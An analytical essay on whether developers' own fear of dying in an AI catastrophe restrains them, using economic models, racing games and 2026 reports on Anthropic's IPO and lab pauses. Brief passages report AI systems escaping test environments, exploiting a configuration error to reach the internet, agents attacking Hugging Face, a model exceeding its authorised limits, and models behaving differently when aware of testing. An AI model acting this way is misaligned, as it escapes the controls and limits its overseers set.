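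Suppose the founder would gain $1 billion from releasing a new system. The $20 billion he puts on his survival describes how he trades money against small risks of death, not a sum for which he would agree to die. He weighs a 10% risk of extinction as a $2 billion loss, so he holds the system back, even though he bears only one part in 8.2 billion of the total loss. He weighs a 4% risk as an $800 million loss, so he goes ahead. He accepts any risk below 5%, which is $1 billion divided by $20 billion. A 5% risk of extinction means about 410 million expected deaths.

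A developer who would gain $20 million would accept no more than a 0.1% risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone, including him, which amounts to 8.2 million expected deaths. Shared fate therefore works well as a deterrent when the risk is obviously high, but poorly when the risk is low for each person and the expected deaths across the whole population are still enormous.

The founder's small share of the loss is harmful only because his share of the gain is larger. Suppose the release is worth $100,000 to an ordinary person who values her survival at $14.2 million. She would accept a risk of death of up to 0.7%. If the founder's gain were as small as hers, relative to the value he puts on his life, he would have the same limit, and his selfish choice would suit her too. Because he gains far more, he will release systems with a risk between 0.7% and 5% that she would want him to hold back.

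### How much risk is growth worth?

The founder's $20 billion is an invented figure. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) instead uses what Americans will pay for safety to ask how much extinction risk people should accept for faster economic growth.

In his simplest model, everybody's consumption grows by 10% for each year that society uses advanced AI, and each of those years carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Let g be the growth rate, δ the yearly risk, and v the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American, v is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption is around $40,000. Another year of AI is worth having as long as

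δ · v < g

At the start, v is 6, and 1% × 6 is 6%, which is less than 10%, so people should use the AI. As they get richer, v rises because they have more to live for and an extra dollar matters less to them. They should stop when v reaches 10, because 1% × 10 is 10%.

How soon that happens depends on how fast extra money loses its value to them. Economists describe this with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is 2 or 3, wellbeing has a ceiling that no amount of money can raise. Jones gets very different answers:

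| γ | Years of using the AI | Increase in consumption | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, people should not use the AI at all in any of the three cases, because 2% × 6 is 12%, which is more than 10%. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration. In his second model, where the risk occurs only once, at the start, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of at most 7.1% if γ is 2, and 2.6% if γ is 3.

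In the model, everyone gets an equal share of the growth and faces the same risk, so the size of the population cancels out. Under those assumptions the shared-fate argument would be correct, and a selfish person would make the same choice as a planner who cared about everybody. Those assumptions don't hold for founders and early employees, because a successful release makes them much richer than other people.

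However, Jones's reasoning also suggests that rich people should be more careful. With γ at 2, somebody who consumes twice as much as the average American values a year of life at 13 years of consumption, so she would refuse the 1% yearly risk altogether. A billionaire should be even more cautious, since another billion would hardly change how he lives. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect shared fate to deter founders, but it assumes they want money for what it buys. A founder may care more about being the person who built the most important machine in history, and a large fortune doesn't necessarily reduce that desire.

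### When fear of death is a reason to hurry

Some people also hope that AI will let them live much longer, so fear of death gives them a reason to build it as well as a reason to hold back. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to risky heart surgery on a patient who may die during the operation but will die anyway without it.

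Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, like that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everybody at once. Launching then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. These are the points at which life expectancy breaks even, not risks that Bostrom recommends taking. Few people, he notes, would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately.

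Bostrom then considers delaying the launch. Safety research may reduce the risk, but in his model about one in 40 people die each year in the meantime. If another year of research would cut the risk from 20% to 10%, it is worth waiting. If it would only cut the risk from 2% to 1%, somebody who wants to live as long as possible should launch now, even though a 2% risk means 164 million expected deaths. In many of the cases he tries, Bostrom favours moving quickly until the system is nearly ready, then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it.

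Jones also finds that longer lives would greatly increase the acceptable risk, because they directly offset the risk of death and don't lose value the way extra money does. If AI extended life expectancy from 100 to 200 years as well as speeding up growth, the acceptable risk would rise from 4.9% to 29% with γ at 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% with γ at 3.

In *Full speed ahead*, a response to Bostrom's paper, Olle Haggstrom calls acceleration in the present circumstances "abhorrent". Bostrom considers what would be good for everyone alive and leaves out the extra profit and glory that might go to the people who launch the system. A founder who expects a longer life and a fortune has two reasons to accept a risk that most people have never agreed to. But a founder who believed that a two-year delay would greatly reduce the risk would, on Bostrom's reasoning, have a purely selfish reason to wait.

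### People who have not been born

To a selfish founder, a 1% chance of human extinction is no worse than a 1% chance of a fatal heart attack, because he would die either way. Jones points out that his own model similarly treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population. He adds that many people feel extinction is worse, and that this could justify accepting less risk.

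One reason to think extinction is worse than the deaths of everyone alive today is that it also prevents future people from being born. At roughly today's rate of 130 million births a year, another 130 billion people would be born over the next thousand years. If they count, the share of the loss that falls on Anthropic's staff drops from less than one in a million to about one in 26 million. Founders may care about their children and grandchildren, but those descendants would be only a tiny fraction of these future people.

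In Jones's model with γ at 2, giving the future more weight lowers the risk worth taking for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%. If society didn't discount the future at all, the acceptable risk would fall to zero. But if AI also halves death rates, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk to above 90%, because so many future people would benefit from longer lives.

That result assumes a choice between taking the risk and never using the AI. If researchers could make the AI safer first, future generations would lose very little from a 20-year delay and could still have the longer lives. People alive today would bear most of the loss from waiting, and a 70-year-old might die before the AI was released. So even if Bostrom is right about what existing people should want, a developer guided by their interests would probably release the AI sooner than is best for future generations.

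*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also warns that models like Jones's use a number describing how one person spreads her consumption over her lifetime to calculate how much extinction risk humanity should accept. Someone can be relaxed about saving for retirement and still worry about human extinction.

### Founders who misjudge the risk

How much fear restrains a founder depends on how likely he thinks a catastrophe is. If he accepts risks below 5% and puts the risk of killing everyone at 1%, he will release the system, even if the true risk is 10%. He isn't being reckless by his own standards, but the expected death toll at the true risk is 820 million.

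Founders have reasons to believe the risk of extinction is low, since that belief lets them keep their jobs, their shares and a good opinion of themselves. Selection makes this bias worse, because people who think the risk is high are less willing to run an AI company. If 20 people could run one, and they put the risk at 1%, 2%, 3% and so on up to 20%, their average estimate would be 10.5%. If only those with estimates below 5% were willing to do the job, the average among the people in charge would be 2.5%.

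Honest testing may not correct the mistake, because AI developers have no measure of safety as reliable as a pilot's fuel gauge. Anthropic tells investors that its models' awareness of being tested is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", Hindustan Times reports. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also says its ability to measure how well its models follow human intentions might decline.

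Still, the selection for low risk estimates is clearly incomplete. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity between 10% and 25%. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, according to Fortune (2026). The figure was 10% when the question specified humans losing control of advanced AI. Amodei is no more optimistic than those researchers were, so a low estimate can't explain why he builds these systems.

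### Age and appetite for risk

Bostrom notes that the old and the seriously ill have the most to gain from an early launch. Suppose a successful launch would add 20 years to everyone's life. A person with 8 years left would break even at a 71% risk of fatal catastrophe, while a person with 55 years left would break even at 27%. Waiting is also worse for the person with less time left, because she is more likely to die before the launch. A healthy 40-year-old founder's chance of dying in the next year is much lower than the 1 in 40 that Bostrom's model assumes, so he should be willing to wait longer than the model implies.

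Age is only a rough guide to what someone stands to lose. An elderly investor may want a slower launch for the sake of her grandchildren, and Haggstrom, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

People also differ in how willing they are to gamble. Most would refuse the coin flip between living twice as long and dying immediately, but a few would take it, and starting a company that will probably fail attracts people comfortable with long odds. Ordinarily, such a founder risks his own savings and his investors' money. If he takes a similar gamble with a dangerous AI system, he also imposes it on people who would have refused.

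### Why share prices leave out extinction

Investors would die in the disaster too, and they can sell their shares in a company they think is dangerous. A falling share price makes it harder for the company to raise money and makes its executives poorer, which might make a developer more careful.

Share prices could make developers bear the cost of catastrophe if they reflected the risk of extinction, but there is little reason for them to do so. Suppose an investor can keep $100 in cash or buy a share that is equally likely to be worth $150 or $60, an average of $105. Now add a 10% chance that everyone dies, which would make both the share and the cash worthless. The average value of the share falls to $94.50 and that of the cash to $90. The share is still worth 5% more on average, so she buys it anyway.

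thezvi makes the same point about Anthropic's shares and bonds. If the company goes bankrupt, bondholders do better than shareholders, but if its AI kills everyone, neither group does better than the other.

A trader who is sure that the market has ignored the risk of human extinction can't profit from correcting the price. If he bets against the developer's shares and everyone dies, he can't collect. Gold, farmland and government bonds wouldn't help him either, because they are worth nothing without living owners. People who expected to die soon might save less and spend more, but that would lower the price of almost all assets, not specifically the shares of the company responsible for the risk.

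If an accident would bankrupt a developer but leave investors alive and the rest of the economy intact, the developer's shares should trade at a discount, because cash would keep its value. But their price can't fall below zero, so shareholders ignore any harm beyond what would wipe out the company.

Investors who own a little of everything have more at stake. A pension fund with 1% of every listed company would lose $50 billion in a disaster that cut those companies' total value by $5 trillion, so it has a financial reason to want Anthropic to be careful. But it can do little to influence Anthropic, because a single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on normal matters, according to thezvi.

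Share prices do respond to the prospect of slower AI development. The Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly technology shares, lost more than $600 billion in value on 14 and 15 September 2026, after Amodei called for a slowdown. Hindustan Times attributes the fall to worries about lower spending on chips. Prices recovered after Amodei and Altman said their companies would not cut investment. Share prices reflect the risk of a slowdown because investors would survive one and have to live with any losses.

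### Anthropic's warning to its shareholders

Anthropic sold its first public shares in November 2026. Its prospectus, the document that tells buyers about the company, says that people inside and outside Anthropic have raised concerns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The concerns are about systems without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security, particularly systems that people misuse or turn into weapons, or that operate with a high degree of autonomy.

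The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Mills considers Anthropic the first company in modern history to include such existential warnings.

Investors were not put off, and by the fourth day of Anthropic's presentations to them, they had ordered about six times as many shares as it planned to sell, as NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom* reports. Anthropic then sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The shares closed 17% higher on their first day of trading.

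An investor who put the chance of extinction at 10% and one who put it at zero could both have paid $83, for the reasons above, so the price doesn't show that these investors think extinction is impossible. The warning also doesn't show how seriously Anthropic takes the danger, because the company has a legal reason to include it, as it did with its warning about insurance. thezvi thinks Anthropic plays the danger down, mentioning existential risk only briefly and trying to sound like a normal company.

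Securities law protects people who buy shares, but everyone else faces the same risk of extinction without a prospectus or a chance to refuse. Chakravorti (2026) argues in the Fortune column *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that AI needs a second prospectus for the public. That would tell people more about the danger but wouldn't make the developer pay for it.

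Anthropic may have given up near-term revenue by limiting the release of its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities, according to NDTV Profit. Fear of a catastrophe might explain that decision, but so might fear of lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity, which are more likely to affect the company next year.

### What insiders say about the odds

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 because he thought AI might wipe out the human race before the decade was over. He said the companies building it were "gambling with our lives". Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

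Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic and leads its research on making AI systems do what their makers intend, agreed with Coxon. The State of AI reports that he wrote "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", put the chance of that above 10% within a decade, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

The simplest version of the shared-fate argument implies that people who saw a 10% chance of dying would stop, but Hubinger hasn't. He may still believe his estimate and care about his own death, because the risk would not fall to zero if he left. If he thinks, for example, that the risk is 10% if he leaves and 9.9% if he stays, he would expect staying to make him slightly safer.

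An engineer who thinks her work makes no difference to the risk has no selfish reason to leave. Unlike a nervous passenger who gets off a plane, she would face the same 10% risk at home, without her salary. Coxon's resignation is therefore hard to explain by fear for his own life alone, unless he expected his warning to change what the companies did. If the warning doesn't change that, Anthropic has lost one of the people most likely to object to a dangerous release.

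We can infer more from Amodei's decision to continue, because he can delay a release, though he may believe that a rival would build the same system anyway. His estimate of 10% to 25% would be too high for the founder who stops at 5%. But it is below the 26.5% to 29% that Jones finds acceptable if AI also doubles lifespans, so someone with Amodei's estimate and high hopes for medicine could continue for purely selfish reasons. He could also continue because he thinks the benefits to other people are worth the risk.

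The insiders' figures also cover the risk from AI over several years, not from a single release. At the opening of trading on 19 November, Amodei said Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, according to Direct Message News. He could consistently expect a high total risk from the whole industry and refuse to release any system he thought had a 1% chance of killing everyone. The founder with the 5% limit would approve ten releases that each carried an independent 1% risk if he gained $1 billion from each. The chance that one of them killed everyone would be about 9.6%.

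## How competition weakens a shared interest in survival

A founder who is afraid of dying in a catastrophe still has to consider what would happen if he held back. Suppose he expects a 5% risk of extinction if he builds a new system, and a 6% risk if a rival builds it instead. Building it himself then lowers his risk by one percentage point, so the fear that was supposed to stop him gives him a reason to go ahead.

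Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that by building AI carefully and setting an example for other developers, Anthropic could make the overall risk lower than if the company didn't exist.

### "If we don't, somebody else will"

The founder's reasoning works only if the rival is very likely to build the system. If there is a 50% chance that the rival will, holding back leaves a 3% risk, which is less than the 5% risk from building. With these figures, building is the safer choice only if the rival is more than 83% likely to go ahead.

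It also works only if building the system stops the rival from building one. If the rival goes ahead too, the combined risk is 10.7%, and the founder would have been safer holding back. Ordinary releases don't stop rivals, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep bringing out new models whatever the others do. A sufficiently powerful system might let its owner prevent anyone else from building another.

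Two rivals can easily both believe that they are the safer one. Suppose each estimates its own risk of causing extinction at 5% and the other's at 6%, so both build. If each system actually carries an independent 6% risk, the chance that at least one causes extinction is 1 − 0.94 × 0.94, or about 11.6%. That means about 950 million expected deaths, nearly twice as many as if only one had built.

The founders can end up here even if they judge the risks perfectly. Suppose each values his survival at $20 billion and gains $1.5 billion from building, whatever the other does, and both know that each system carries a 6% risk. A 6% risk costs a founder $1.2 billion, and an 11.6% risk costs him $2.3 billion. His overall gain or loss is then:

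| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Founder holds back | $0 | −$1.2 billion |
| Founder builds | +$0.3 billion | −$0.8 billion |

The founder does better by building, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both build, and each is $0.8 billion worse off than if neither had. Both would gain from a binding agreement not to build, but each would be tempted to break it if the other couldn't check.

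### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

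A success is worth 1 to the team that wins and 1 − e to the other teams, where e measures how much they mind losing. A disaster is worth 0 to everybody. At e = 0 teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 they mind a rival's success as much as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s · e to it, so the cut gains it ε · s · e/μ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. No team wants to change its safety level once the gain equals the cost, which happens when

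s = μ/(e · n)

If this is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With μ = 2 and e = 1, for example, two teams choose complete safety, but five teams choose a safety level of only 0.4, which makes the chance of disaster 60%.

The model also gives results for teams that know their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ still at 2, the chance of disaster is:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
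|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More rivals usually make the race more dangerous, and, surprisingly, more information about the teams' abilities usually does too. A team that knows it is weak can hope to win only by taking risks. If all the teams know each other's abilities, the leader takes as many precautions as it can without letting the runner-up overtake it.

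Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and e is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, which would give it about a 30% chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, there is a 60% chance of a success worth 0.5 to the runner-up. Both options have an expected value of about 0.3, so the runner-up has no reason to overtake and the leader can stay at 0.6. With a lead of only 0.1, the leader would have to cut its safety to 0.2 to keep the runner-up from overtaking.

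Adding teams can make the race safer in one situation, where each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than cutting corners. With μ at 10 and e at 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

### What drives the result

Every team in the model suffers the full effects of a disaster, even one that a rival caused. Despite this shared fate, the teams still take large risks because they don't want to lose, cutting safety helps them win, and they can't make a binding agreement.

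The most questionable assumption is the value of e. A founder who loses the race is alive and probably still rich, so e = 1 seems far too high for a commercial rivalry. If he values his survival at $20 billion and would gain another $1 billion by winning, e is only 1/21. With five such founders and μ at 2, the risk is zero if nobody knows anyone's ability, but 5.8% if everybody does. A 5.8% risk is much lower than the figures in the table, but it still means about 470 million expected deaths. The value of e could be higher if the founder believes that a rival would use superintelligence to take control of the world. Amodei comes close to this belief when he says that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

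The model also has only one winner and one launch. Real developers release many systems, which adds to the total risk but also lets them learn from smaller accidents. The model has no courts, regulators or customers to punish a careless team. All the teams in it agree on how much risk remains at a given level of safety, but real developers don't.

### Why the most optimistic developer sets the pace

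Suppose a new kind of system carries a true extinction risk of 6%, and any developer that puts the risk below 5% will build it. If each developer has a 40% chance of underestimating the risk that badly, the chance that the system gets built is 40% with one developer and 92% with five who judge independently. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, and it resembles the winner's curse among insurers.

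In practice, developers read the same research and hire each other's staff, so five developers' judgements are unlikely to be independent. The chance would then be lower than 92%, though still higher than with one developer.

Once an optimist has started, more cautious developers have less reason to wait. A company that put the risk at 8% might have held back if nobody else had been building. It now has a reason to hurry if it believes that the optimist is careless and that it could build a safer system first. If the founder with the 5% limit was sure that a rival would otherwise build a system with a 6% risk, he would accept a risk of up to 11% from his own, because that is only five points more than he would face anyway.

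Google may have kept going while other developers slowed down. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google may think its safeguards are better, or it may want to catch up, so the releases don't show that it considers the risk lower than its rivals do.

### The harm of speeding up a rival

A developer that makes its rivals hurry increases the risk from their systems as well as from its own. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, imagines a developer near the frontier that publishes details of its model and training methods. Companies further behind start to catch up, and the leaders respond by moving faster and taking less care. Weil strongly supports liability, but he concedes that making the first developer pay for the resulting harm would be neither appropriate nor feasible.

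Suppose one developer's release leads a rival to skip some tests, which raises the chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 0.5% to 0.6%. That adds $10 billion of expected harm, and the first developer expects to pay none of it. Strict liability wouldn't change this, because victims would still have to show that the release caused the disaster, which would be hard when the rival itself chose to skip the tests. A rule that made developers pay for one another's disasters would make the first developer bear some of the added expected cost.

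Developers also get no reward for making their rivals safer. As Weil points out, many companies can use the same advance in safety research, and such advances are hard to keep secret. If a technique costs $100 million to develop and saves each of five companies $40 million in expected damages, it is worth $200 million to them together, but no single company has a financial reason to pay for it. Weil suggests prizes and other public subsidies for such research.

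Amodei thinks that competition can provide some of this reward, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When new recruits tell him that they chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible for things that job candidates can see, such as published safety policies, but less so for an undisclosed decision to skip a test. Amodei also admits that Anthropic can do more to raise other companies' safety standards if it is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

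### One company's accident, everyone's reputation

An accident at one developer can cost the others money too. Anthropic's prospectus warns that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could damage the industry's reputation and lead to "sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The Three Mile Island accident damaged the nuclear industry's reputation and led to stricter regulation.

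When one developer's accident hurts the whole industry, each developer has a reason to care about its rivals' safety but less reason to pay for its own. Suppose an accident costs five equally large developers $20 billion each in lost business. The developer that caused it bears only $20 billion of the $100 billion loss, and its rivals bear the other $80 billion. If customers instead blame only the company responsible, it bears more of the loss, and its rivals may even gain.

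When companies in an industry share a reputation, a careful developer has a selfish reason to want safety rules that bind everyone. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

### Signs of racing in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The racing model predicts something close to this when everyone knows who is ahead, because only a company with a large lead can take precautions without being overtaken.

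Anthropic later pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, says the company would never have to keep this pledge because at least one rival would always refuse to slow down. But there is a serious argument for the condition. A laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims, according to Fudan University's summary of a report that proposes a joint pause.

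Writing on thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz sees the same logic in Anthropic's prospectus. He concludes that the company will let in outside evaluators on its own, but that it considers the rest of its plan for slowing AI worthless unless the whole industry joins in. He also says its core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals without this. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that AI's capabilities could outpace safety.

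Anthropic's change of policy is better evidence of racing than the prospectus. Any company selling shares has to warn investors that competitors might overtake it, but nobody required Anthropic to weaken its pledge.

### OpenAI's pauses

Developers also slowed down several times in 2026, which is harder to explain as racing. In August, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model had escaped from its test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). The pause lasted two weeks, but OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

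In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training again. This time it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They found several previously unknown flaws, including some that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

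Fear of lawsuits, regulation and bad publicity would explain both pauses. Each followed a known failure, and OpenAI resumed training in September after repairing the weaknesses it had found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of those organisations could sue. If OpenAI had carried on as before and its agents had attacked another company, a court could much more easily have found OpenAI careless.

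Fear of catastrophe could also explain the pauses, though OpenAI's executives already had reason to fear catastrophe before July. Amodei says the Hugging Face attack was one of two things that convinced him that AI progress had to slow down, and OpenAI's executives may have reacted similarly. The timing of the pauses doesn't show which fear mattered more, but their length gives a clue. Eleven days is enough to repair a test environment, while nobody claims it is enough to learn how to control superintelligence.

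OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests. Concern about customers explains this decision well. A business will be angry if an agent working on its computers goes beyond its instructions, and it can switch to Anthropic or Google. So OpenAI had a good commercial reason to withhold the model even if its executives thought the risk of extinction was zero. Mowshowitz was already looking ahead to GPT-6.2 Astra by the time Anthropic had published its prospectus, so shelving one version may not have hurt OpenAI much.

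### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks in August, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Its models had been involved in incidents that Amodei describes as similar to OpenAI's but less severe, so the same motives could explain the pause.

Anthropic gave up more by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that it had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, Tech Trenches reports. A company that cared only about winning would be unlikely to do this, though fear of lawsuits and regulators could also explain the delay, given the model's hacking abilities.

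The most useful test of the theory is the delay Amodei announced on 30 November. Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January at the earliest, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

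With no accident to answer for, expected damages seem a weaker explanation here than for OpenAI's pauses. Several other motives remain:

- **Protecting its property.** The prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to make the new model harder to steal, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). A thief could use a stolen model for an attack, but could also sell it or compete with Anthropic, so the company would want to prevent theft in any case.
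- **Reputation.** Several safety researchers had left Anthropic. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had publicly declared that it was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people had protested outside its offices on the day its shares began trading.
- **Regulation.** Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made safety laws more likely, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*. Anthropic and OpenAI both pointed to their own pauses when they asked for stricter rules, as Grande (2026) reports, and lawmakers may listen more to a company that has already slowed down.
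- **Fear of catastrophe.** This is the reason closest to Amodei's own. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That goes against the replacement argument, because a rival might then build it instead. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would recognise that it had reached that point.

Outsiders can't easily judge how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But smaller-scale research is continuing and will recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company released two new models on 9 November. It accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, since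 a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher on the day of the announcement. Investors may have thought the delay would prevent a theft or an accident, or they may have ignored it. The shares had fallen the week before, and the index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced many funds to buy. So the rise doesn't show that investors reward caution, but they evidently didn't see a six-week delay as a disaster.

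None of these delays contradicts the racing model, because in that model a leader uses its lead for safety. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic clearly had the best AI model available that autumn, and six weeks is shorter than a lead of a few months. OpenAI's pauses were even shorter. Better evidence against the racing model would be a company that stopped even though it was already behind, or a leader that stayed paused until a rival overtook it.

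### Calls to slow down together

In September Amodei proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, whatever its rivals did. But the limits depend on other companies taking part, and Amodei says that some agreements would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals. He also wants democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

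By November Amodei was asking for legislation that would, among other things, make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own, which Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposes that Anthropic might need six more generations of models to reach dangerous levels of ability. Over that span, the 14-day wait would add 84 days, while the proposed wait would add 360 to 540.

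In a race, it makes sense for Anthropic to ask more of everyone than it does alone. In the example of the two founders, each gains by building if the other is free to build, but both are better off if a law stops them. A selfish founder could sincerely ask for such a law and keep building until it passed. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published an essay on the same day as Amodei's, proposing limits on how far superintelligence should surpass human abilities. According to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

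A founder could also want such a law for less admirable reasons. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that it would let the leading companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, but a start-up that reached the frontier would have to comply. Amodei also thinks companies should remain liable if they fail to take reasonable care, but that liability alone can't ensure safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees because "the incentives do not line up".

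A law or an agreement to slow down would work only if outsiders could check that developers were obeying it. Amodei's embedded evaluators could do this, but Mowshowitz says that developers are giving them less access than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives evaluators another reason to be careful about what they publish. A report that a rival is skipping safety tests might help regulators stop it, but a report that the rival is only two weeks behind could make the leader skip tests too.

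## Misuse and misalignment compared by size of harm

Businesses and scammers who pay for a coding agent both want it to follow instructions, and a business may cancel its subscription if it doesn't. So a developer may win customers if it prevents misalignment, but it loses at least the scammers if it prevents misuse.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes how AI companies gain by making their systems do what paying users want, even if that weakens the safeguards against misuse. Developers might therefore already count much of the cost of misalignment as their own, but very little of the cost of misuse.

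### Why misalignment might be the better-priced risk

The argument below is a reconstruction. Several writers support parts of it, but none of them makes exactly this comparison.

1. Customers reject systems that disobey them.
2. A developer can't escape the harm if its own system gets out of control.
3. It therefore pays the developer to prevent misalignment.
4. Misuse falls on outsiders, and the misuser takes the blame.
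5. The developer therefore bears more of the cost of misalignment than of misuse.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes commercial reasons for developers to make AI safe. If nobody could stop house-cleaning robots from killing people's cats, he would expect companies to have trouble selling the robots, so not many cats would die. Accidents are also expensive for manufacturers. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. But much of the harm from a dangerous AI system would fall on people other than its developer, so Carlsmith doesn't conclude that developers will be careful enough.

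Rohin Shah, who now leads safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, said in 2019 that he expected developers to be careful because extinction would kill them too (AI Impacts, *Conversation with Rohin Shah*).

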